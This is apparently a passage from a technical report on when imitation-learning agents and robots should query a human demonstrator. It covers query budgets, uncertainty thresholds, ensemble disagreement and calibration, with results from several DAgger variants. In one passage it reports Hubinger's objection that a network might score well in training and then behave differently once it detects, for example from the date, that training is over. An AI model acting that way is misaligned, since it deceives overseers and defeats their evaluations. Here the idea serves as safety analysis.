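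If several agents share one human, it is not enough for each agent to calculate its own cut-off. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With these two tasks, the human should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the human can resolve, the human should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for the third task. Wang and colleagues use this example to prove that no priority score based on one task alone is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask.

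### Spending a fixed share of the steps

Many designers cannot quantify the harm of a mistake but know how much time the demonstrator has. If the demonstrator can take 1% of the steps, the designer can set the cut-off at the 99% quantile of recent uncertainty scores, so that out of 1,000 recent scores, the ten highest lie above it.

The idea goes back to SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested in a car-racing simulator. A second network learned to predict whether the imitator's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold, and if so, the demonstrator drove. Zhang and Cho chose the threshold so that about 20% of the initial examples counted as unsafe, and kept it fixed. In the first tests, the demonstrator, a rule-based program, drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.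 This share fell as the imitator learned, because its errors exceeded the threshold less often.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer directly set a target rate for *interventions*, which are unbroken series of queries during which the human controls the robot. The robot requests an intervention when either of two scores, novelty or risk, exceeds its threshold. Novelty is the variance among the actions that five separately trained networks propose. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task. The risk score covers familiar but delicate moments, such as lowering a ring onto a peg. For a target of 1%, each threshold is the 99% quantile of that score over the states the robot has visited, and the program recalculates both thresholds after every episode.

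In a simulated ring-and-peg task with this target, novelty triggered interventions at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. Each rate is close to the target, but because each threshold gets the full allowance, together they can trigger up to twice as many interventions as the designer intended. The method also depends on both estimates being accurate. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the target could vary over time, for example by being lower at night, when fewer operators are available.

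A quantile threshold works badly for scores that take only a few values. For example, if every candidate model is deterministic, θ is always 0 or 1. If θ is 1 on 3% of recent steps, the 99% quantile is also 1, and no score can exceed it. The imitator still has to query on those steps because every action has probability zero under some model, so it queries on 3% of steps instead of the intended 1%.

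*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) takes its quantile from the training data instead of from recent steps. Its imitator is a diffusion policy, a network that gradually turns random noise into an action. The uncertainty score is the network's training loss, calculated for the action it has just generated. In most of the tasks, the robot asks for help when the score on two consecutive steps exceeds the 99% quantile of the losses on the training data. Requiring two steps filters out brief fluctuations. The program sets a new threshold after each round of training.

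In one test, a robot learned to push an object from two demonstrators, who preferred to turn it in opposite directions. Diff-DAgger asked for help in every episode that would have failed, but also in 48% of those that would have succeeded. A method based on disagreement among five networks asked in 29% of the failing episodes. Lee and colleagues suspect that the networks disagreed strongly even on the training data, where both directions were correct, so a threshold set at a quantile of that disagreement was too high to pick out unfamiliar situations. They consider a missed query worse than a needless one, because a needless query only adds an ordinary demonstration, while after a missed one the robot can end up far from any useful situation.

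### One quantile at three stages

Setting the threshold at a quantile of recent scores keeps the workload steady, whether or not the queries are worthwhile. Suppose again that a query takes up one minute and a mistake 100, that the score is an accurate probability of a mistake, and that steps not listed below carry no risk. The imitator sets its threshold at the 99% quantile of its last 1,000 scores.

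| Stage | Risky steps per 1,000 | Chance of a mistake on each | Queries, cost rule | Queries, quantile | Total cost in minutes, cost rule | Total cost in minutes, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After learning | 10 | 0.05% | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| After a shift | 200 | about 20% | 200 | 10 | 200 | 3,810 |

At first the two rules agree. Once the imitator has learned, the quantile rule takes ten minutes of the demonstrator's time to prevent mistakes that would lose half a minute. After a shift, such as a change of machine, it leaves 190 risky steps without a query, and mistakes on those steps lose 3,800 minutes on average. These figures assume that answers on some risky steps do not make the others safer.

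The failure after the shift develops gradually. The old cut-off is low, so the imitator queries on all of the first ten risky steps. The scores from those steps then enter the record and raise the cut-off to their level. If the scores on risky steps vary at random around 20%, the imitator queries on about 40 of the first 200 risky steps and on only about 10 of the next 200.

A quantile of the training scores, as in Diff-DAgger, avoids this because new scores do not move the threshold until the next round of training. The query rate can then rise after a shift, possibly beyond what the demonstrator can handle. Alternatively, the cost rule can trigger queries, with the budget used only as a warning. If 20% of steps are above the cost cut-off and the demonstrator has time for 1%, the operators need more staff or a slower imitator, and raising the cut-off would only hide the shortage. Some newer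 gates adjust the threshold to reach a target success rate instead of a target workload.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

With a single threshold, control may pass back and forth every few steps. SafeDAgger has this problem because the robot takes over again as soon as its classifier predicts a small enough error. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the human as

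burden = L × switches + human actions,

where L is the time that one change of control takes, in units of one action. If a human takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20L + 20. If the human takes over twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. With L = 5, these come to 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger, described earlier, starts querying at one level of error and stops at a lower one. It relies on a predicted error only to decide when to start. During an intervention, it can compare the human's action with the one the robot would have taken, so it stops when the actual difference is small enough.

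In three simulations of running and walking robots, LazyDAgger reduced changes of control by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. The extra queries that come with longer interventions can offset this saving. LazyDAgger had the lower burden in the first simulation however long a change of control took, but in the second it did so only if a change took longer than 4.3 actions, and in the third only if it took longer than 7.6. SafeDAgger's single threshold may therefore be the better choice for an operator who is already watching the screen.

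The difference was larger with a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth. Over ten attempts, LazyDAgger needed 21 changes of control and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 changes and 34 actions. LazyDAgger completed eight attempts and SafeDAgger two. With nine more actions but 32 fewer changes of control, LazyDAgger takes less of the human's time if a change takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. However, Hoque and colleagues gave the two thresholds the same value in this experiment, so a gap between them cannot explain the improvement. It must come from ending interventions based on the measured difference between the robot's and the human's actions instead of the predicted one.

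ThriftyDAgger has even stricter conditions for returning control to the robot. The robot takes over again only if its action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited. The ring-and-peg experiment, in which each method started with 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps, shows the drawback of these conditions. The comparison included HG-DAgger, in which a human watches the robot throughout and decides when to intervene.

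| Method | Interventions | Queries | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

With an intervention target of 1%, the human controlled the robot on 42% of the steps, for about 49 steps at a time. The target limits how often interventions begin but not how long they last. ThriftyDAgger also trained on 2.7 times as many answers as SafeDAgger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better timing from the effect of more data.

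A second experiment provides better evidence about timing. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the average participant controlled the robots for 179 actions over 7.9 interventions, compared with 234 actions over 22.1 interventions with SafeDAgger. With less human help, the robots still completed more tasks (9.2 instead of 3.0), and the average participant found 33 pairs of cards instead of 18.

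### Budgets for software agents

*When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to language-model agents. In the study, a small model carries out tasks on websites and can request a demonstration from a larger model, GPT-4o, after it fails. Because the query comes after the mistake, it can only help with later tasks. Its benefit also depends on whether GPT-4o can do the task. GPT-4o solved 84 of 125 tasks on one benchmark and 73 of 150 on the other.

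The program therefore looks up similar earlier failures and calls the teacher only if the teacher succeeded on enough of them. The cut-off is 35% on the first benchmark and 30% on the second. If the program finds too few similar cases, it calls the teacher anyway. This rule and a method for shortening the training examples together reduced teacher calls by 22.6% on average. The number of tasks the small model solved rose from 37.5 to 40.5 in one of four comparisons and fell by 2 to 4 in the other three.

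In a replay of 111 recorded failures, of which the teacher could solve 40, the gate called the teacher 85 times and obtained 35 useful demonstrations. The same number of random calls would have produced about 31. Cut-offs from 25% to 35% gave similar results, with 79 to 92 calls and 35 or 36 useful demonstrations. The small gain over random calls suggests that most of the teacher's failures are hard to predict from similar tasks.

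In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a hard limit of one, two or three questions per task in simulated customer service. They counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to two more if it was hard to read or not worth asking. The limits reduced demands on the user's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their reward.

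The limits appear to have little effect on this reward because the agents earned much of it without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the additional reward from asking. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points, on a scale of 100, per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for unlimited questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention is therefore better off with a limit of three. This applies the cost rule using a tradeoff between reward and attention that the researchers measured instead of assuming.

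Instructing the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. The best limit also depended on the model. With a penalty of three points per unit, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a limit of two or three, and the other five did best with a limit of one. All of these results come from simulated users, and the value of asking depended on how readily those users volunteered information.

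### When the budget runs out

The bounds on divergence assume that the demonstrator answers every query the trigger calls for, which is no longer true once the budget is spent. Suppose θ is 0.5 on 20 later steps, and the imitator acts on the lowest probabilities after scaling them up. Each step can double the probability of an action, so together the steps can multiply the probability of an event by about a million, for example from one in a billion under the demonstrator to one in a thousand. A single step with θ = 1 removes the bound. The disagreement also persists, as in lock-in, because no new answers arrive.

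One option when the query budget runs out is to stop. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper on imitation with limited expert labels, training ends with the first episode in which either the query budget or the interaction budget runs out. In deployment, the imitator can continue until the trigger next calls for a query. The bounds cover everything it does up to that point, but not the consequences of stopping. A program that writes emails can stop at any time, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction does something the demonstrator would not have done.

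Waiting for the next day's budget preserves the whole guarantee if nothing changes in the meantime. LazyDAgger similarly assumes that the robot can pause while a human takes over. The delay does less harm if the agent can continue with work that does not depend on the answer, as in the model by Wang and colleagues.

If the imitator must act before the human can answer, the designer can specify a default action, such as slowing down. The divergence guarantee then covers this action only to the extent that the demonstrator would have chosen it. In the earlier example of the robot at a doorway, every model gives waiting a probability of 0.5. A robot that always waits there doubles that probability each time, or multiplies it by 1,024 over ten such steps. If the demonstrator would never take the default action, the KL divergence is infinite. The designer therefore needs an argument that does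 not rely on imitation to show that the default is harmless.

The last option is to act anyway, as the customer-service agents did once Zhang and colleagues refused them further questions. With a limit of three questions, this lowered their reward by only 2.8 points, but each mistake affected only one simulated conversation. Where mistakes are irreversible, acting anyway is the worst of the four options, because the imitator acts alone on the steps where its models disagree most.

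A designer can make all of this less likely by keeping some queries in reserve. Zhang and colleagues did not count required steps, such as identity checks, towards their limit. An imitator could similarly reserve part of its budget for steps where θ is close to one or a mistake would be irreversible. The total budget should also be well above the expected number of queries. If a run needs 500 queries on average, the chance that it needs 5,000 or more is at most 10%, whatever the distribution.

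## Allowing for uncertainty estimates that are wrong

The calculations so far assume the imitator has the exact posterior weight of every candidate model. In practice it has an approximation, often a few trained networks used in place of the full list. The effective value of α may then differ from the one the designer chose, or the imitator may query on steps it would have handled well and fail to query on steps it gets wrong.

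### Evidence counted twice

An imitator becomes overconfident if it treats related answers as independent. Suppose a demonstrator decides once to pass an obstacle on the left, and the robot's camera records two frames of the maneuver. If the candidate models ignore the previous frame, the imitator counts one decision as two answers.

With a uniform prior, counting all the evidence β times raises each model's weight to the power β, apart from rescaling. When β is 2, a model with 1% of the leading model's weight appears to have only 0.01% of it. If the leading model holds most of the weight, another model enters the top set only if its correct weight is at least about

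α^(1/β)

times the leader's. An α of 10⁻⁴ therefore works like 10⁻² when β is 2. If the robot records twenty frames of each decision, it works like 0.63. This formula is derived here from the test for membership in the top set, and Cohen and colleagues do not give it.

In the example with three models and two actions, the correct weights were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table compares the effect on queries of using these weights, their squares (which count the evidence twice) and their square roots (which count it half as much).

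| Weights used | Score of model 2 | Score of model 3 | Query probability at α = 0.05 | Query probability at α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.091 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Squared | 0.0099 | 0.00012 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Square roots | 0.24 | 0.074 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At α = 0.05, squaring the weights removes model 2 from the top set, and the query probability falls from 0.3 to zero.

Overconfidence also weakens the guarantee that the true model stays in the top set. With a uniform prior, the true model leaves only if its correct weight falls below α^(1/β), so the bound on the chance that it leaves rises from α/w to α^(1/β)/w. For w = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁴, counting the evidence twice (β = 2) raises the bound from 1% to a useless 100%. A designer who knew β could restore the original bound by setting α = (δw)^β, which is 10⁻⁸ for δ = 0.01.

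An underconfident imitator wastes the demonstrator's time instead. At α = 0.05, taking square roots raises the query probability to 0.8. In the travel agency example, an imitator that gave each answer half its proper weight would need about 280 answers per client, rather than 140, to rule out a wrong model.

### The limit of a small ensemble

An ensemble usually gives its members equal weight. With K members, the one in place n holds 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so the last one scores 1/K. Any α at or below 1/K therefore admits all of them. With five networks, α = 0.2 and α = 10⁻¹⁴ produce the same top set and the same queries. An α of 10⁻⁴ would exclude a network only if the ensemble had more than 10,000 of them. (This limit is also a calculation made here, not a published result.)

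Admitting every network doesn't help if none of them resembles the demonstrator. If one training run in 100 finds the right behaviour, five runs have a 95% chance of missing it, and a designer would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The designer can reweight the networks according to the demonstrator's answers so that α can again distinguish between them, but this doesn't add any new models.

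### Where the errors come from

Several faults can produce a wrong estimate, and they affect queries and divergence in different ways.

| Source of error | Effect on queries | Effect on divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate matches the demonstrator | They often stop once the closest candidate has won | It keeps growing for as long as the imitator runs |
| The top models make the same mistake | There are none on the steps where they share it | It grows each time such a step comes up |
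| The approximation covers only one kind of solution | There are too few where another solution would act differently | It grows on those steps if the other solution is the right one |
| The inputs shift | There are too many about harmless changes, or too few about harmful ones | It grows on the harmful changes that the imitator misses |

Suppose a demonstrator turns left half the time, but the only two candidate models give left probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7. While both are in the top set, the lowest probabilities are 0.4 for left and 0.3 for right, so the imitator queries with probability 0.3. Neither lowest probability exceeds the demonstrator's own, so the imitator still never favours an action by more than a factor of 1 + θ. The lowest probabilities stay at or below the demonstrator's as long as, for each action, at least one model in the top set does not overestimate that action's probability,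 even if no model is perfect.

As answers accumulate, the evidence favours the first candidate. With equal prior weights and α = 10⁻⁴, the second leaves the top set after about 138 answers, or 460 steps. The disagreement mass is then zero, so the imitator stops querying and turns left 40% of the time for the rest of the run. This adds about 0.02 to the KL divergence per step, or about 200 over 10,000 steps.

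An approximation can also miss solutions that are in the designer's model class. A *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network, and *dropout* switches off random parts of a network and compares the results. Both explore variations on a single solution. If a driving network has learned to follow the white line, its variations will probably follow the line too. Another network might fit the same demonstrations by following the car in front, but the approximation misses that possibility, so its uncertainty estimate stays low where the car leaves the line.

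### Whether trained networks disagree enough

Members of an ensemble may also err together. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vlad Mikulik suggested that the approximation itself might give the top models correlated errors. Cohen agreed and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected more broadly that training a network is a local search that ends with one model, the easiest to find, whereas Cohen's imitator compares many. Kosoy replied that random starting weights or noise during training might yield something like the several most probable models, and that a designer could also estimate confidence from a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network. Hubinger answered that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, so repeating the search may not help much. He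 expected networks to become more alike as they grow.

Kosoy also suggested training a predictor on artificial environments, where the true probabilities q are known, and rewarding its predictions p by

1 − (1 − d) · max (p + e)/(q + e),

where the maximum runs over outcomes and d and e are small constants. A query earns zero. With d = 0.1 and e = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while giving a 10% probability to something impossible loses about 90. A predictor that maximized this reward would therefore query unless it was nearly certain of the probabilities. Kosoy thought the formula probably needed changes.

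Hubinger objected that a network might score well in training without pursuing that reward, then behave differently once it recognized that training was over, for example from the date. Kosoy replied that the network could not recognize this if the real environment were drawn from the same distribution as the artificial ones, which is a form of realizability. Kosoy thought the main weakness of Cohen's proposal was realizability rather than the difference between Bayesian inference and deep learning. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty would then lie in that assumption, but seriously doubted that it was practical.

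Later measurements support part of Hubinger's prediction. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) made 72 comparisons among public language models and also trained a family of small models that predict text character by character. They measured disagreement among ensemble members by the *spread*, which is the average member's loss minus the loss of the members' pooled prediction. The spread falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so models ten times larger have 17% to 37% less spread.

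However, the error that remains after pooling falls faster, with exponents from 0.17 to 0.33, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the models' avoidable error. How fast this share grows depends on how unpredictable text is in itself, which is hard to estimate. Shrinking disagreement is therefore not by itself a sign that large models are becoming more overconfident. But errors that all the members share produce no disagreement at any model size.

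If models of a demonstrator behave like models of text, moving to a network ten times larger should lower θ by roughly 9% to 21%. This estimate relies on the fact that, for similar predictions, spread is proportional to the square of the differences in probability, while θ is proportional to the differences themselves. If the designer keeps the old cut-off, the imitator will query less often.

Ensembles that take less compute to train lose much more spread. Copies of a model that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the spread between independently trained models. Many designers instead freeze one network and train several small sets of additional weights for it, a method called LoRA. In experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, LoRA copies that split off late had a quarter to half the spread of full copies that split off equally late. Together with their formula for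 late splits, this implies that about 8% to 15% of the independent spread remains, which would reduce θ to roughly 30% to 40% of its value. A training penalty for agreement increased the spread, but mostly by making individual members worse.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains one way that ensemble members can come to agree. If each member is itself an average over many smaller models, the differences between members vanish as the number of smaller models grows. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, show this clearly. The variance between two independent averages of 100 trees is about a hundredth of the variance between two single trees, even with no new data. A large network that internally averages over smaller models could hide disagreement in the same way.

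Young also shows that the amount of disagreement between ensemble members can depend on choices unrelated to the demonstrator. When the data don't determine part of the model, disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights, and doubling that scale quadruples the variance between members.

### Evidence from robot policies

Robot imitation policies allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the uncertainty scores with actual failures. A common measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for random scores.

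Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained policy and measured how differently the copies turned random noise into actions. Across tasks, the rank correlation between this disagreement and failures was 0.71 for a policy with 550 million parameters, 0.53 for one with 900 million and 0.44 for one with 6 billion. The policies also differ in design, so size may not explain the decline. A score based on the entropy of a single policy's actions did worse, with correlations of 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29, so for the largest policy it tended to be higher on tasks where the robot did better.

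As an alarm during a run, the disagreement score reached a balanced accuracy of 72% (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes for which it raised no alarm). It raised no alarm for 81% of successes, which implies that it caught only about 63% of failures. In the tests on a real robot, four copies reached 78% and two copies 73%, but four copies took about 2.5 times as long per decision as a single policy. With the same reduced amount of computation, randomly perturbing the weights of one network reached 68%, almost as good as the 70% from adding a second network.

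In Keller and colleagues' reproduction, the two-policy disagreement score correlated less strongly with task failure than a simple count of each task's demonstrations did (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.82). Among starting situations within one task, the score's AUROC was only 0.55. The best alternative, the distance between the network's internal representation and those of its training demonstrations, reached 0.61. The entropy scores were near chance or below it.

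This test is more relevant to an imitator, which usually knows its task and has to decide at which steps to query. Chance limited how well any score could do, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation. Even so, ranking the situations by the result of a single earlier run was more than twice as good as the best uncertainty score at selecting cases for a stronger policy.

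How well a score works also depends on what has changed. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) compared the actions of one robot policy with those of four randomly perturbed versions. It also tested a score based on how much five actions sampled from the unperturbed policy varied. The results below are for three sets of tasks in which the objects had moved.

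| Task set | Policy's success rate | AUROC, perturbed weights | AUROC, sampled actions | Balanced accuracy, perturbed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 44% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 90% |
| Object handling | 21% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 61% |
| Task goals | 33% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 79% |

Every row uses the same method, policy and kind of change, yet the score is excellent in one set and poor in another. A designer who had tested the method only on the first set would have expected it to do far better on the second than it did.

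Shifts also distort stated probabilities. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A language model that used dropout had an error of 8.8 percentage points on familiar questions and 38.6 on engineering questions. It answered 40% of the engineering questions correctly, so if all its error there was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 78%. The paper's method, which fits a distribution over LoRA's additional weights instead of a single set, reduced the errors to 5.7 and 20.4 points, though it answered slightly fewer engineering questions correctly (37.5%).

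None of these robot experiments tested a Laplace approximation of the policy's weights. The closest evidence is the results for perturbed weights, which suggest that exploring weights near one solution can be useful even though it covers only a small part of the possible weights.

### A wrong scale and a wrong ranking

Moving the cut-off can correct some of these errors completely and others not at all. For example, suppose an imitator's true chances of a mistake in three situations are 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and its designer wants it to query only in the last.

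| True chance of a mistake | Score with the wrong scale | Score with the wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

If the scale is wrong and every score is ten times too low, a cut-off of 5% triggers no queries, but lowering it to 0.5% triggers exactly the queries the designer wants. If the ranking is wrong and the most dangerous situation has the lowest score, any cut-off low enough to trigger a query there also triggers one in the other two situations.

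*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a lemma stating that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores a language model gives to answers cannot change which answer comes first, because it leaves their order unchanged. Likewise, any cut-off on a transformed uncertainty score triggers queries on the same steps as some cut-off on the original score.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) calculate what a better ranking could achieve for classifiers that may decline to answer. Applying their benchmark to an imitator that is right on 90% of steps, a perfect ranking would lead it to query on exactly the 10% it gets wrong and make no mistakes. With a random ranking, the same number of queries would leave mistakes on 9% of all steps. Rabanser and Papernot find that applying an increasing function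 to the uncertainty estimates rarely closes much of this gap, and that substantially improving the ranking requires a method that also uses the features of the input.

Lee and Har's experiment appears to include an error of scale. On the spatial tasks, action entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 but a balanced accuracy of only 63%. Lee and Har had set the cut-off using successful runs without moved objects, and it no longer separated failures from successes well. A different cut-off would have done better with the same scores.

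In the Diff-DAgger experiments by Lee and colleagues, the ensemble of five networks seems to have made both kinds of error. When the robot learned to push an object from one demonstrator, the ensemble asked for help in every episode that would have failed, but also in 89% of those that would have succeeded. A higher cut-off might have helped. When the robot had to plug in a charger, the ensemble asked in 22% of failing episodes and 73% of successful ones. Moving the cut-off would have raised or lowered both rates together. The exact figures for this task are doubtful, because the reported accuracy of 37% is impossible with those two rates.

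Errors of scale that vary between situations can look like errors of ranking. If a robot's scores are right in daylight but ten times too low in fog, a foggy step with a 5% risk gets the same score as a daylight step with a 0.5% risk. No single cut-off works in both conditions, but using a separate cut-off for each does, if the robot can recognize fog.

Unlike moving the cut-off, changing α can reorder situations. Suppose that in situation A, models 1 and 2 agree completely and model 3 predicts something else, while in situation B, models 1 and 2 differ slightly and model 3 agrees with model 1. Situation B has the higher θ if α excludes model 3, but situation A does if α admits it. A smaller α can therefore correct a wrong ranking when the missing disagreement comes from a model that the imitator has but the larger α excludes.

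### Testing the remedies

Lowering α is the right fix for overconfidence when its strength is known. It doesn't help when the top set already includes every model in the ensemble, or when the models share a mistake. Under misspecification, it only delays the problem. In the example with candidates at 0.4 and 0.7, lowering α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ keeps the second candidate in the top set for about 276 answers instead of 138.

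The designer can also *temper* the likelihood by raising each model's probability for an answer to a power η below one. If the imitator counts its evidence β times, η = 1/β cancels the error exactly. With a uniform prior, tempering has about the same effect on the top set as lowering α to α^(1/η). Tempering has the advantage of leaving a non-uniform prior unchanged, and it preserves the bound α/w on the chance of losing the true model even if the evidence needed no correction.

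Tempering can also protect the best of several wrong models. Cohen and colleagues consider it plausible that an imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely does. That requires the best approximation to stay in the top set, which their theorem doesn't guarantee. In the example, each answer multiplies the weight of the 0.7 candidate relative to the 0.4 candidate by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 or 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.125, which is above one, so the argument that compared 1/W to a share price no longer works.

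With η = 1/3, the average factor falls to about 0.999, so the argument works again, and the chance that the 0.4 candidate ever leaves the top set is at most α divided by its prior weight. This calculation is new to this report, and a designer cannot use it to choose η without knowing how the demonstrator behaves. Tempering also cannot turn a candidate at 0.4 into one at 0.5, so once the other candidate has left the top set, the divergence grows as fast as before.

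To remove that divergence, the designer has to widen the model class. If the class also contained a candidate at 0.5, that candidate would eventually gain the most weight as answers came in. With a uniform prior, a hundred times as many models makes w and α each a hundred times smaller, so in the worst case the query constant S grows by a factor of 10⁸. In a problem as easy as the travel agency's, however, the same reduction in α would add only about 60 queries.

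Training more networks from new random starting weights does not necessarily widen the class. If a car's perception system misses hand gestures, a thousand networks that rely on it will miss them too. The designer needs networks with other sensors, designs or training data. Rabanser and Papernot similarly treat limited model capacity as a source of error separate from ranking, and recommend a more capable model or training from a stronger teacher.

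A *random query floor* sets a minimum probability of querying on every step, whatever the score. With a floor of 1%, the imitator queries with probability θ or 0.01, whichever is larger. The query rate therefore cannot fall to zero, and a million steps require at least 10,000 queries on average.

The floor helps with small mistakes that recur. If all the top models share a mistake about a common situation, the imitator would repeat it forever without the floor. With a 1% floor, it acts alone about 99 times on average before the first answer reveals the mistake. That answer corrects the behaviour only if another candidate predicts it or the networks can learn from it. In the example with candidates at 0.4 and 0.7, the extra answers would only keep confirming the 0.4 candidate.

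The same floor lowers the probability of a single fatal mistake from 100% to 99%. A floor high enough to make such a mistake unlikely would have the demonstrator making most of the decisions. For rare, irreversible steps, the designer therefore needs a separate trigger for queries, such as a list of actions that always require approval. The floor also collects answers on steps where the score is low. Without these answers, the operators could not discover that the low scores are wrong, and a rule that corrects the threshold during use would have no evidence of the error.

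## Adjusting the threshold from the demonstrator's answers

Each answer shows what the demonstrator would have done on that step. If the imitator also records what it was about to do, its operators can work out how often it is wrong at high and low uncertainty scores, and adjust the threshold accordingly. Several robot systems do this automatically during use. But the answers come from an unrepresentative set of steps.

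### Mistakes without answers

Suppose an imitator takes 1,000 steps and queries only on the 100 with the highest scores. It would have made a mistake on 30 of those 100, and it makes 45 mistakes that nobody notices on the 900 steps where it acts alone. The threshold therefore catches 30 of 75 mistakes, or 40%. But the records contain only the 30 that queries prevented, so the threshold seems to catch every mistake.

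A random query floor also collects answers on low-score steps. With a floor of 10%, the imitator queries on about 90 of the 900 low-score steps and finds an average of 4.5 of the 45 mistakes there. A plain count is still misleading, because 30 of the 34.5 mistakes found on average have high scores, which would make it seem that the threshold catches 87%. Counting each answer 1/p times, where p is the probability of a query on that step, corrects this. The same weighting made random queries work in selective sampling, and statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each mistake found through the 10% floor then counts as ten, so the estimated total is 30 + 4.5 × 10 = 75 on average.

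The estimate is right on average but varies a lot from run to run. If the imitator finds two of the low-score mistakes, it estimates 20, and if it finds seven, it estimates 70; the standard deviation is about 20. With a floor of 1%, each mistake found counts as 100, the standard deviation rises to about 67, and 64% of runs find no low-score mistakes. With the smaller floor, a run must be ten times as long to reach about the same relative precision, and by then the imitator has made as many random queries as it would with the larger floor.

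*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete method on random queries and this weighting. At every step, the learner either predicts or queries, so, like an imitator, it gets no feedback on its own predictions. Its predictions are sets of labels, and a threshold determines how many labels go into a set. The learner keeps a running total for each candidate threshold and queries with a fixed probability ε. After a query, it computes the reward R that each threshold would have earned, which is highest for a strict threshold whose set contains the right label, and adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to that threshold's total. On steps without a query, it adds 1 to every total. If ε is 0.01 and R is always 0.8, 100 steps include one query on average, so they add an average of 99 × 1 − 19 = 80, which is the total reward the threshold would have earned.

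Skalse and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/3) for a run of T steps, or 1% for a million steps. The expected share of steps with a correct prediction then falls short of the designer's target by on the order of T^(−1/3), even if every query counts as a failure. With 100 possible thresholds and a million steps, their bound on the shortfall is about five percentage points. They also prove that varying the query probability with the situation cannot improve this guarantee in the worst case, although it may help when the inputs follow a pattern.

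However, the theorem assumes that all the inputs are fixed before the run, whereas an imitator's actions affect what it encounters next. The method can estimate how well a different threshold would have done on the steps that occurred, but not on the steps that threshold would have led to.

### ConformalDAgger

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use the same weighting to adjust a robot's uncertainty score after every answer. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the action that the robot plans, and the robot queries when the interval is wide. If the human's action falls outside the interval, the answer is a *miss*, and otherwise it is a *hit*. After each answer, the limit of the interval moves outward by

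(step size / query probability) × (miss − target miss rate),

where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. A negative result moves the limit inward. Without an answer, the interval stays the same.

With a step size of 0.006, a target miss rate of 0.1 and a query probability of 0.2, each update uses the step size divided by the query probability, which is 0.03. A miss widens the interval by 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027, and a hit narrows it by 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the interval settles at a width where about one answer in ten is a miss. If the human answered on every step, the changes would be 0.0054 and 0.0006. Each answer here counts five times as much because it also stands for, on average, four steps without one.

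These larger jumps can make the intervals much too wide. Zhao and colleagues tested the update on Amazon's share price, using a large step size and revealing the true price on randomly chosen days. The average interval was 47 wide when they revealed 90% of prices, 78 at 50% and 425 at 10%. The intervals contained close to the target of 90% of prices in the first two cases and 94% in the third. Reducing the step size to a tenth cut the average width in the third case to 47, with 90% of prices inside.

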